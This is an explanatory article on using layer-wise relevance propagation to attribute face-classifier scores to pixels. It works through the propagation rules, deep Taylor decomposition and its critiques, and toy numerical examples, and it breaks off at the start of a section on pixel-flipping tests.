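# Layer-wise relevance propagation as a way to locate the most relevant pixels in face-classification networks

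## Face-classification networks and the question of relevant pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It takes the score that the network gave to one class for one image and divides that score among the pixels, working backwards through the network one layer at a time. The resulting relevance map gives every pixel a number, which is positive if the pixel counted towards the class and negative if it counted against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in general. For a network that names people from photographs, the map shows which parts of a face counted for or against a particular name.

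Accuracy alone doesn't show which pixels a face-classification network relies on. A network can identify someone from the shape of their nose, their haircut, or lighting that happens to recur in their training photographs, and its test accuracy may be the same in each case. Knowing how the network computes its score for each person helps explain what a relevance map adds and where it could mislead.

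### From pixels to one score per person

Most work on LRP and faces uses convolutional networks. The running example here is VGG-16, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, where Simonyan and Zisserman developed it (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). The design is old, but it appears in LRP studies of age, gender and identity. It has sixteen layers with adjustable weights, thirteen of them convolutional and three dense.

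The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. A convolutional layer passes a set of small filters over them. Each filter in VGG-16 is a block of weights three pixels wide and three high, extending through all the channels of its input. At every position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The same weights are used at every position, so the first layer, with 64 filters of 27 weights each, needs only 1,728 weights. It outputs 64 grids, one per filter, with large values wherever the image matches that filter. Filters in this layer typically respond to edges and patches of colour.

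After each convolution comes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Together the two steps give the output $a_j$ of a unit $j$:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i a_i w_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ are the unit's inputs, $w_{ij}$ the weights on them and $b_j$ the bias. LRP works backward from this sum to find how much each term $a_i w_{ij}$ contributed.

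VGG-16 has five pooling layers that shrink the grids. Each divides every grid into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each block, which halves the width and height. The grids go from 224 positions across to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, while the number of filters per layer rises from 64 to 512. Units in later layers also depend on larger patches of the image. Two stacked 3×3 layers cover a 5×5 patch and three cover 7×7, as Simonyan and Zisserman point out, and pooling enlarges the patch further.

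The last pooling layer outputs a 7×7 grid with 512 values at each position, or 25,088 numbers in total. Neighbouring grid positions correspond to points 32 pixels apart in the photograph. The late layers therefore retain only coarse information about location, so a pixel-level map requires tracing the computation back through all the earlier layers.

The last layers are dense, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. VGG-16 has two dense layers of 4,096 units each, followed by a dense readout layer with one unit per class. These three layers contain most of the network's weights. According to the layer-by-layer count in the Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the first dense layer alone has about 103 million of the roughly 138 million weights.

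The readout has no ReLU. Its raw output for a class is the logit, which can be positive or negative:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k a_k w_{kc}$$

If the classes are people, $z_c$ is the network's score for person $c$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

If a network gives three people logits of 8, 6 and 1, the softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and less than 0.001. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A patch of skin that raises everyone's logit by the same amount therefore has no effect on which person the network picks, but it still contributes to the winner's logit, which is the quantity LRP usually divides up.

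### Pretraining, fine-tuning and two datasets

Training sets the network's weights by adjusting them step by step on labelled images, so that the correct class gets a higher probability. Training well over a hundred million weights takes a great many images, but researchers studying faces often have only a few thousand.

When the dataset of interest is small, researchers usually train the network in two stages. Pretraining fits the whole network to a large dataset. Fine-tuning then replaces the readout with a new one for the task of interest and continues training on the small dataset, adjusting all or some of the weights. To reduce the amount of training, researchers often freeze the convolutional layers, which keep computing the features they learned in pretraining. In the standard VGG-16, a new readout for 100 people has 409,600 weights, around 0.3 per cent of the total, and a small collection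 of photographs can be enough to fit them.

Pretraining can have more than one stage. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier VGG-16 model for estimating age that started with ImageNet weights and was then trained on IMDB-WIKI, a set of 523,051 labelled faces from the film database IMDb and from Wikipedia. Its developers completed both stages before turning to the smaller benchmark on which they wanted the model to do well.

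ImageNet is one of the two pretraining datasets that matter most for identity. It is a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images in August 2014. "Trained on ImageNet" nearly always refers to the much smaller subset used in the annual competition described in that paper, which has 1,000 categories, about 1.3 million training images and one label per photograph. The pictures came from Flickr and other search engines. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) summarises the categories as covering animals, plants, foods, tools and environments such as lakesides. The task does not involve telling one individual from another.

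Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2015), in *Deep Face Recognition*, assembled the VGGFace dataset of 2.6 million images of 2,622 people and trained a deep network to tell those people apart. They wanted to give academic researchers data closer to what large companies had; their comparison table lists 200 million images of 8 million people for Google. Harvey (2021), in *VGG Face*, reports that they took popular names from IMDb's celebrity list, downloaded 200 images for each of 5,000 candidates from Google's image search, and had annotators judge which candidates had enough usable pictures. They then dropped names that overlapped with two existing test sets. They released web addresses rather than the images, and Harvey found no sign that anyone pictured had consented.

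VGG-16 is an architecture and VGGFace is a dataset, though the names are easy to confuse and both come from the same Oxford group. One can train VGG-16 on VGGFace, which contains images of a few thousand celebrities, or on a dataset of a thousand kinds of object. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore start the same face task with features learned from very different images. If the convolutional layers then stay frozen, the new readout can use only those features, and it would not be surprising if the relevant pixels differed too.

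### Identity, gender, age and matching

Identity classification means choosing among a fixed list of known people. The network has one logit for each person on the list and no others. If the face belongs to a stranger, the softmax probabilities still sum to one, so someone on the list gets the highest probability.

Gender and age classification work the same way as identity recognition, but with different classes. The Adience benchmark, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used, has 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people, each labeled with one of two genders and one of eight age groups. A gender network therefore has two outputs and an age network has eight, and each output covers many different faces. Evidence that helps with one task may be useless for another. For example, wrinkles around the eyes help indicate age but do little to distinguish two seventy-year-olds. Findings about a relevance map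 for "female" therefore may not apply to a map of the same photograph for a particular woman's name.

Face matching is further from ordinary classification, because a matcher decides whether two images show the same person, who may never have appeared in training. It reduces each face to an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares the lists. One way to get an embedding is to train an identity classifier and use the values of an intermediate layer. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) objected that this is indirect and that the layer may not generalise to new faces. Their system, FaceNet, instead trains on triplets, each with two images of one person and one of somebody else. It learns to output 128 numbers per image that place the matching pair close together and the third image further away. Such a system has no logit for a named person, so LRP has to start from another quantity.

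### Four meanings of "relevant"

When an identity classifier correctly names the person in a photograph, a request for the most relevant pixels could mean any of four things.

- **Contribution:** how much of the score came from this pixel. The answers for all the pixels should add up to the score, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$, with $R_p$ the relevance of pixel $p$ and $f(x)$ the logit for the image $x$.
- **Sensitivity:** how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_p$.
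- **Removal:** whether the network would still give the same name with the pixel covered up.
- **Separation:** whether the pixel favours this person over somebody similar, which concerns the difference between two logits, $f_A(x) - f_B(x)$.

A toy example shows how much these can differ. A scorer with three input pixels and no hidden layers distinguishes between two people, A and B, who look alike except that A has a mole. Each person's logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and B's logit also includes a bias of 1.

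| Pixel | Value | Weight for A | Weight for B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Eyebrow | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mole | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Bias | | | | 0 | 1 |
| Logit | | | | 18 | 13 |

The forehead contributes most to A's score. The eyebrow has the highest sensitivity, since a change of one unit there moves A's logit by 4. But neither affects the choice between A and B. A still scores higher than B when the forehead is set to zero (8 to 3) and when the eyebrow is set to zero (16 to 11). Only the mole distinguishes the two people, and setting it to zero makes B score higher, by 13 to 12.

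Removal and separation pick out the same pixel in this example, but they may not in a deep network, where evidence can be redundant. For example, a pooling unit might take the larger of two equal signals, one from each eye, and produce an output that favours A over B. Covering either eye alone would not change the output, so testing one eye at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though covering both would make the output collapse.

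Removing pixels is also complicated because one can only replace a pixel's value, not delete the pixel. Black, grey and blurred patches are different interventions, and a hard-edged patch may activate filters that respond to edges. For this reason, Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues (2016) covered eyes and mouths with skin colour in *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*.

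A pixel's contribution is harder to define than the table makes it look. In a purely additive scorer, each pixel's share is clear, but with ReLUs and pooling, many different divisions add up to the same total. Bach and colleagues require the relevance in every layer to sum to the output, and they acknowledge that this does not single out one division. Further rules have to determine how each unit shares out its relevance. The meaning of a positive value also depends on the reference point. Bach and colleagues set up the method for a classifier whose output crosses zero when it changes its answer, so zero means complete uncertainty. An identity network is uncertain between two people when their logits are equal, whatever their value. A map of one logit divides up its distance from zero, but the network's decision depends on its distance from the runner-up.

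The main families of explanation methods correspond fairly well to these meanings. Lapuschkin and colleagues list occlusion methods, which cover parts of the image and observe the output; gradient-based sensitivity analysis; and methods that pass a quantity backwards through the network, including LRP. Occlusion directly tests the effect of removing pixels, but it is slow because covering the pixels of a 224×224 image one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

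LRP scores each pixel by how much it contributes to the network's output. This definition does not guarantee that removing the highest-ranked pixels would change the predicted identity, or that those pixels distinguish a person from a lookalike. Researchers have had to test this experimentally, for instance by masking the top-ranked pixels and measuring accuracy, or by computing relevance maps for two identities on the same photograph and comparing them.

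### From general images to faces, 2015 to 2020

Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation in July 2015, before it was applied to faces. They tested it on everyday photographs, synthetic images of geometric shapes and handwritten digits, and on a pre-trained ImageNet network. The method applied to an older family of classifiers as well as neural networks.

The following year, Arbabzadah and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original LRP paper, applied the method to faces. They retrained age and gender networks to predict how people would rate a face for happiness, attractiveness, confidence and intelligence. They used 2,222 rated photographs, half for training and half for testing, and tried fine-tuning either the dense layers alone or the whole network. They then used LRP to investigate which features, including facial expressions, influenced the predictions.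 Their paper also shows maps for the original age and gender networks, so it applied LRP to those tasks before the 2017 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues. The later study was much more systematic, covering four architectures, several ways of aligning the faces and different starting weights.

In *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks trained for face classification* (June 2020), Crawford, Margalit and colleagues applied LRP to VGG-16 networks fine-tuned to identify 101 members of a university community.

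## How relevance is passed from an identity score back to pixels

An LRP calculation begins with an ordinary run of the network on the photograph. The software stores the output of every unit, because the backward pass needs those numbers. It then goes through these steps:

1. Choose a person $c$ from the network's list. This is usually the top-scoring person, but it can be anyone.
2. Set the relevance of that person's logit to its own value, $R_c = z_c$, and the relevance of every other logit to zero.
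3. Divide each unit's relevance among its inputs in the layer below, and add up what each input receives. Repeat this layer by layer down to the pixels.
4. Add the relevance of the red, green and blue values at each pixel, which leaves one number per pixel.
5. Draw the numbers as an image, with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones.

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from the score before the softmax. If the network has named the wrong person, they suggest starting from the correct class instead, which brings out the pixels that counted towards the right answer. (Face matchers need a pairwise form of LRP instead.)

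Nearly all the choices are in step 3. Let $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ be the relevance that unit $j$ passes down to its input $i$. Bach and colleagues require that

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j .$$

An input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it, and each unit passes down exactly as much as it got. Together these give conservation across the whole network:

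$$z_c = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p .$$

The last two steps both lose information. Adding up the colour channels makes a pixel look neutral if its red value counted strongly for the person and its blue value equally strongly against. To draw the map, Bach and colleagues divide every value by the largest absolute value in it, so that all values lie between −1 and 1. This removes the size of the logit, so a map of a weak score can look as intense as a map of a strong one. They warn that scaling each image separately assumes that at least one of the classes is present, and that otherwise a few pixels of noise may dominate the picture. None of the classes is present when an identity network is given a stranger's face. Their remedy is to scale a whole set of images by one common maximum.

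### Conservation leaves the map open

Conservation allows many divisions of the score and does not guarantee that any of them is meaningful. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which a classifier adds up its inputs' contributions and its score is divided among the inputs in proportion to the absolute sizes of those contributions. If the contributions are 2, 1 and −2, the score is 1 and the shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The shares add up to the score, but the third input gets positive relevance even though it lowered the score.

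In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give two cruder examples. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels. The other assigns all of it to the first pixel, so every face would get the same explanation, a single pixel in the corner. Both conserve relevance, and neither produces a negative value for a positive score. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can list every property a meaningful map should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest.

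Bach and colleagues also suggest that where a unit's relevance and total input are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution should get at least as much relevance as one with a smaller positive contribution. This constraint rules out the dot in the corner, but it doesn't determine how much relevance each input gets.

### The basic rule on a three-pixel face

A very small network is enough to show what the rules do. Its "photograph" has three pixels, with values eye = 1, nose = 1 and hair = 2. It has two hidden units, two identities and no biases:

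$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\text{eye} + \text{nose} - \text{hair}) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{nose} + \text{hair}) = 3$$

$$A = 3h_1 + h_2 = 6, \qquad B = -h_1 + 2h_2 = 5$$

The network picks A by a small margin.

For any network, let $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, and let $z_j = b_j + \sum_i z_{ij}$ be the unit's total before the ReLU. The LRP-0 rule divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

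$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

The explanation of A starts with a relevance of 6. The hidden units contributed $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $1 \times 3 = 3$, so each receives 3. The inputs to $h_1$ contributed 2, 1 and −2, which add up to 1, so their shares of $h_1$'s relevance are 2/1, 1/1 and −2/1. This gives the eye 6, the nose 3 and the hair −6. The inputs to $h_2$ contributed 1 and 2 out of 3, which gives the nose 1 and the hair 2. In total, the eye gets 6, the nose 4 and the hair −4, which add up to 6 as conservation requires.

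Unit $h_1$ had a relevance of 3 and passed on 6, 3 and −6. These values are large because the unit's inputs nearly cancel, so the rule divides by a small total. Bach and colleagues point out that the relevance passed down can grow without limit as the total approaches zero. Several of the other rules limit this growth.

### Rules for hidden layers and for pixels

The LRP-ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator:

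$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

The constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero and absorbs some of the relevance, mostly at units whose inputs nearly cancel. Samek and colleagues say this makes the map sparser, because relevance from weak or contradictory evidence shrinks towards zero. As a result, the map no longer adds up to the logit. A very large ε would leave almost no relevance in the map.

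The αβ rule avoids the cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Any bias is added to the sum that matches its sign. The condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$ preserves the total relevance when a unit has contributions of both signs. A unit such as $h_2$, which has no negative contributions, would pass on $\alpha$ times its relevance unless the software makes an exception for it.

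Notation for this rule varies, so older papers are easy to misread. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign between the two terms and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Later papers would therefore call the $\beta = -1$ setting in the age and gender study by Lapuschkin and colleagues α2β1, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α2β1 worked well on the fairly shallow CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

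With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the negative term disappears, and what remains is the z-plus rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j .$$

The rule has no settings to tune, and the shares never exceed one. Samek and colleagues suggest it as a default for every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, but say its maps tend to be too unselective on ordinary image classifiers. The rule cannot produce negative relevance from a positive score, so it cannot mark a feature as evidence against that identity. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that in deep networks its maps may also hardly change when a different class is explained.

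The γ rule is a compromise between LRP-0 and z-plus. It comes from an overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and it strengthens the positive weights without discarding the negative ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j .$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ in the LRP-$\gamma$ rule gives LRP-0. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches z-plus. Any biases enter the denominator as weights on an input with the value 1.

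The αβ and γ rules assume that inputs are zero or positive. That holds after a ReLU, but pixel values are often negative once the software has subtracted an average from them. All the rules so far also multiply by the input, so a pixel with the value zero gets no relevance at all. If zero stands for black, the pupils of the eyes could never score. Montavon and colleagues propose two rules for the pixel layer that avoid both problems. The $w^2$ rule is for inputs that can take any value, and it divides relevance by squared weights:

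$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j .$$

The $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can have, $l_i$ and $h_i$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(a_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\, R_j .$$

Under this rule, a dark pixel can count as evidence for an identity if a bright pixel in the same place would have lowered the unit's output.

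Finally, the flat rule gives each of a unit's $n$ inputs the same share, $R_j / n$, regardless of how much each contributed. It is used to stop the calculation at some intermediate layer and spread the result over the patch of image that each unit depends on. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it in some of the lowest layers because their networks' filters ranged from 2 to 11 pixels across, which would otherwise have made some maps coarser than others.

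The table shows how each rule divides the relevance of 3 at $h_1$ in the small network. For the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule, pixel values run from 0 to 3.

| Rule | Eye | Nose | Hair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −3 | 1.5 |
| α2β1 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| γ = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| z-plus (α1β0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| $z^{\mathcal B}$ | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
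| $w^2$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An ε of 1 is far larger than anyone would use in practice, but it makes the loss of relevance easy to see. Although the other rules all conserve the total, the relevance they assign to the hair ranges from −6 to 1.

### Pooling and biases

LRP needs no separate rule for ReLUs. It passes the relevance of a unit's output unchanged to the unit's total input, and the layer's rule then divides that relevance among the units in the layer below. A unit whose output is zero normally has no relevance to pass on.

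In a max-pooling layer, such as the five in VGG-16, the largest value in each block receives all the relevance. Bach and colleagues derive this rule as the limiting case of a family of averages that give larger values more and more weight. If the two eyes send nearly equal signals to a pooling unit, the slightly stronger one still gets all the relevance. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Samek and colleagues describe merging batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, into the neighbouring convolutional or dense layer before the backward pass.

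Biases are the main reason why conservation is only approximate in real networks. Under LRP-0, a unit with bias $b_j$ passes down

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

If a unit's inputs contribute 3 in total, it passes on three quarters of its relevance when its bias is 1 and one and a half times its relevance when its bias is −1. One can leave the difference unassigned or divide it among the inputs as Bach and colleagues suggest. Dividing it keeps the total relevance unchanged, but some of the relevance assigned to pixels then comes from a constant that would be the same for any photograph.

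### Composite LRP

Few studies of image classifiers now use the same rule in every layer. The usual combination, composite LRP, applies LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, calls this a recommended "best practice" for deep convolutional networks and traces it to 2020 work by Kohlbrenner and colleagues. It also describes a variant that uses the flat rule in the lowest layer or layers.

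Lapuschkin and colleagues had already combined rules this way on faces in 2017, using LRP-ε with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the dense layers, α2β1 in the convolutional layers and the flat rule nearest the input.

The signed weights in the few dense layers determine which features count for one class and against another, so a rule that keeps signs is useful there. LRP-0 becomes noisy as it passes through the many convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues argue that it's often impractical to separate the positive and negative effects of each pixel at this depth. They prefer to assign relevance to groups of neighbouring pixels, which can be done with rules that favour positive contributions.

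This is sensible engineering advice, but Samek and colleagues themselves report an exception. On a network that answers questions about images of simple objects, using z-plus in every layer of the image part worked better than a composite. They recommend searching over rules and settings when map quality can be measured objectively. *EVO-LRP* (2025) does this with an evolutionary algorithm, tuning LRP separately for faithfulness, sensitivity and sparseness and then combining the resulting maps. It also subtracts a map for all classes together from the map for one class, to remove what the classes share. The combined maps are visibly sharper than those from standard methods. But such a search can only be as good as its measure of quality, and a sharper map of a face is not necessarily closer to what the network computed.

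### LRP-0 is gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives the same map as multiplying each pixel's value by the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel. To prove this, let $g_i = \partial z_c / \partial a_i$ be the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to a unit's output $a_i$. It is enough to show that $R_i = a_i g_i$ in every layer.

At the logit itself the claim holds, because $R_c = z_c$ and the derivative of $z_c$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it holds for all units $j$ in some layer. For an active unit without a bias, the output equals the total input, $a_j = z_j$. LRP-0 then gives the layer below

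$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\; a_j g_j = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i g_i .$$

The last step is the chain rule. Inactive units drop out because they pass back neither relevance nor gradient, and a max-pooling unit sends both to the winning input. So the claim holds for every layer down to the pixels, where it reads

$$R_p = x_p\, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_p} .$$

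Sixt and colleagues credit the result to three papers from 2016 and 2017. In the small network, the gradients of A are 6 for the eye, 4 for the nose and −2 for the hair. Multiplying them by the inputs 1, 1 and 2 gives 6, 4 and −4, as before.

Units with a total near zero are less of a problem than the formula suggests, because their relevance is proportionally small and the factor $a_j$ cancels in the proof. The equality still holds with biases if the denominator includes them, but the map then no longer adds up to the logit.

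Under LRP-0, a face map does not really separate contribution from sensitivity, because it is the gradient, which measures sensitivity, multiplied by the photograph. The map therefore contains both the photograph's pattern of light and dark and the gradient's noise. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical images, a problem researchers call shattered gradients. If LRP adds anything to the gradient, it must do so through its other rules.

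### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules mostly on heuristic grounds. Later in 2015, Montavon and colleagues tried to derive such rules from Taylor expansions, in a method they called deep Taylor decomposition.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point $\tilde{x}$. If the function is zero there, the point is a root, and the expansion divides the whole output among the pixels:

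$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) .$$

A good root would be a photograph almost identical to the original but without the thing that the network detected. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a street scene in which only the building is blurred. For a face, the root might be the same picture without whatever made the network recognise the person. Finding such a picture for a whole deep network is difficult. The search may fail, or it can end at an image that people can't tell apart from the original.

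Their solution was to expand each unit separately. Suppose that a unit's relevance is its output multiplied by a constant, $R_j = c_j a_j$. The relevance is then a rescaled ReLU of the layer below, and above zero a ReLU is a straight line. If $\tilde{a}$ is a point where the unit's total input is just zero, the share of input $i$ is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = c_j\, w_{ij}\,(a_i - \tilde{a}_i) .$$

Different roots produce different rules. For $h_1$ in the explanation of A, the constant is 3 and the actual input is (1, 1, 2). Lowering only the inputs with positive weights, in proportion to their values, brings the unit's total to zero at (0.67, 0.67, 2). With this root, the formula gives 2, 1 and 0, the same result as the z-plus rule. The root nearest to the input in Euclidean distance is about (0.67, 0.83, 2.17), and it gives 2, 0.5 and 0.5, as the $w^2$ rule does. A root at (0, 0, 0) gives 6,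 3 and −6, as LRP-0 does.

In this interpretation, z-plus compares the face with one whose eye and nose signals are a third weaker, while LRP-0 compares it with a blank image. Samek and colleagues attribute LRP-0's noise to this comparison, because a blank image is so far from the photograph that irrelevant differences enter the result. In their summary, the αβ rule has a deep Taylor interpretation only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so the α2β1 setting that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for age and gender doesn't have one.

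Montavon and colleagues tried the method on pairs of handwritten digits. A network with one hidden layer of 400 units learned to output 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 was present beside a distractor from 4 to 9, and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity analysis put a considerable amount of relevance at the blank image border. A Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the total relevance. The $w^2$ and $z^{\mathcal B}$ rules conserved the total and produced no negative values, and the $z^{\mathcal B}$ maps lined up well with the digits. Montavon and colleagues could prove conservation and positivity for this type of network, with its biases held at or below zero. VGG-16 is much deeper, and its biases are not restricted in this way.

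In deeper networks, the argument requires treating $c_j$ as a constant, although it also depends on the input. Samek and colleagues defend this as a local approximation, arguing that two nested sums dilute the dependence. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, criticize this step and several other parts of the theory.

Sixt and Landgraf base their objection on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within one linear piece, the gradient is constant, so a first-order expansion is exact. Outside that piece, the gradient may be completely different, and the error is unbounded. A valid root must therefore lie in the same piece as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that going layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region.

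The result depends on how the roots vary with the input. If each root stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the recursive procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root, plus the relevance at the root. If the root is zero and the relevance there is also zero, this becomes gradient times input, which the theory was supposed to improve on. If the roots move with the input, their rate of change also affects the result. The theory does not restrict that rate, so a suitable choice of roots could justify any relevance map.

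Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the roots fall, using a three-layer network with ten units per layer, random weights and non-positive biases. They computed roots for 1,000 random inputs, and none of the four rules they tested kept all its roots in the right linear piece. For the γ rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7 per cent of the roots were in the right piece, and in 13.85 per cent of cases the network's output at the supposed root was the same as for the original input. The network was tiny and untrained, so these percentages can't be carried over to a face classifier. The test is still enough to show that these rules can choose roots outside the right piece, and deeper networks generally have more linear pieces.

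I think the fair reading is narrower than "LRP is wrong".

A rule can give useful maps even when its derivation fails, but it loses its theoretical guarantee. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to choose between the rules, and they quote the advice in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to ask which kind of explanation people find most understandable. That criterion favours maps that look right, but a map that looks right is only weak evidence of whether a network identifies people by their eyes or by the background.

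### Two identities, several rules and the effect of removal

In the small network, the choice of rule substantially changes the map for A. Under LRP-0 the map was 6, 4 and −4. Under z-plus, $h_1$ and $h_2$ again receive 3 each. Unit $h_1$ passes 2 to the eye and 1 to the nose, and $h_2$ passes 1 to the nose and 2 to the hair, so all three pixels end up with 2.

For B, the readout contributions are −1 from $h_1$ and 6 from $h_2$. LRP-0 passes −2, −1 and 2 from $h_1$ to the eye, nose and hair, and 0, 2 and 4 from $h_2$, for totals of −2, 1 and 6. A composite with LRP-0 in the readout and z-plus below it keeps the −1 and the 6, but distributes them using only positive contributions. The eye gets $-1 \times 2/3$, or about −0.67, the nose gets $-1/3 + 2$, or about 1.67, and the hair gets 4.

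These maps can be compared with a direct test, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and reruns the network. A falls from 6 to 3 without the eye and to 2 without the nose, but rises to 10 without the hair.

| | Eye | Nose | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, LRP-0 | 6 | 4 | −4 |
| A, z-plus | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A, fall in score on removal | 3 | 4 | −4 |
| B, LRP-0 | −2 | 1 | 6 |
| B, LRP-0 above, z-plus below | −0.67 | 1.67 | 4 |
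| B, fall in score on removal | −1 | 1 | 6 |

For A, LRP-0 gives the eye the most relevance, but removing the nose lowers A's score more. Z-plus gives all three pixels equal relevance. The hair's relevance is positive because the rule discards its negative contribution to $h_1$ and keeps its positive contribution to $h_2$, even though removing the hair would raise A's score. For B, LRP-0 happens to rank the pixels in the same order as removal does, and two of the three values match.

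The eye's score of 6 is too high because the gradient of 6, though correct at the actual input, holds only until the eye's value falls to 0.5. At that point $h_1$ reaches zero, and darkening the eye further has no effect. Since $h_1$ contributed 3 to A, A can lose at most 3 through it.

Removing a pixel also changes B's score, and so can change the network's decision. Without the eye, B scores 6 and A scores 3. Without the nose, B scores 4 and A scores 2. Without the hair, A scores 10 and B scores −1. The effects of removing single pixels also don't sum to the effect of removing them together. Removing the eye lowers A's score by 3 and removing the nose lowers it by 4, but setting both to zero lowers it by only 4, because removing either one is enough to switch off $h_1$.

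## What happens when the highest-scoring pixels are masked

Setting one pixel to zero and rerunning the small network was an easy way to check its relevance maps. A masking test applies the same idea to real photographs. It removes the pixels with the highest relevance, runs the network again, and repeats this with more and more pixels removed. If the map has found the pixels the network relies on, the score should fall quickly, and faster than when the same number of pixels are removed in some other order.

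### Pixel flipping

The original LRP paper used a test of this kind on images of digits, removing pixels by flipping them between black and white. The test is still called "pixel flipping", although most later versions don't flip pixels. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by relevance and replaced them one at a time with random colour values.

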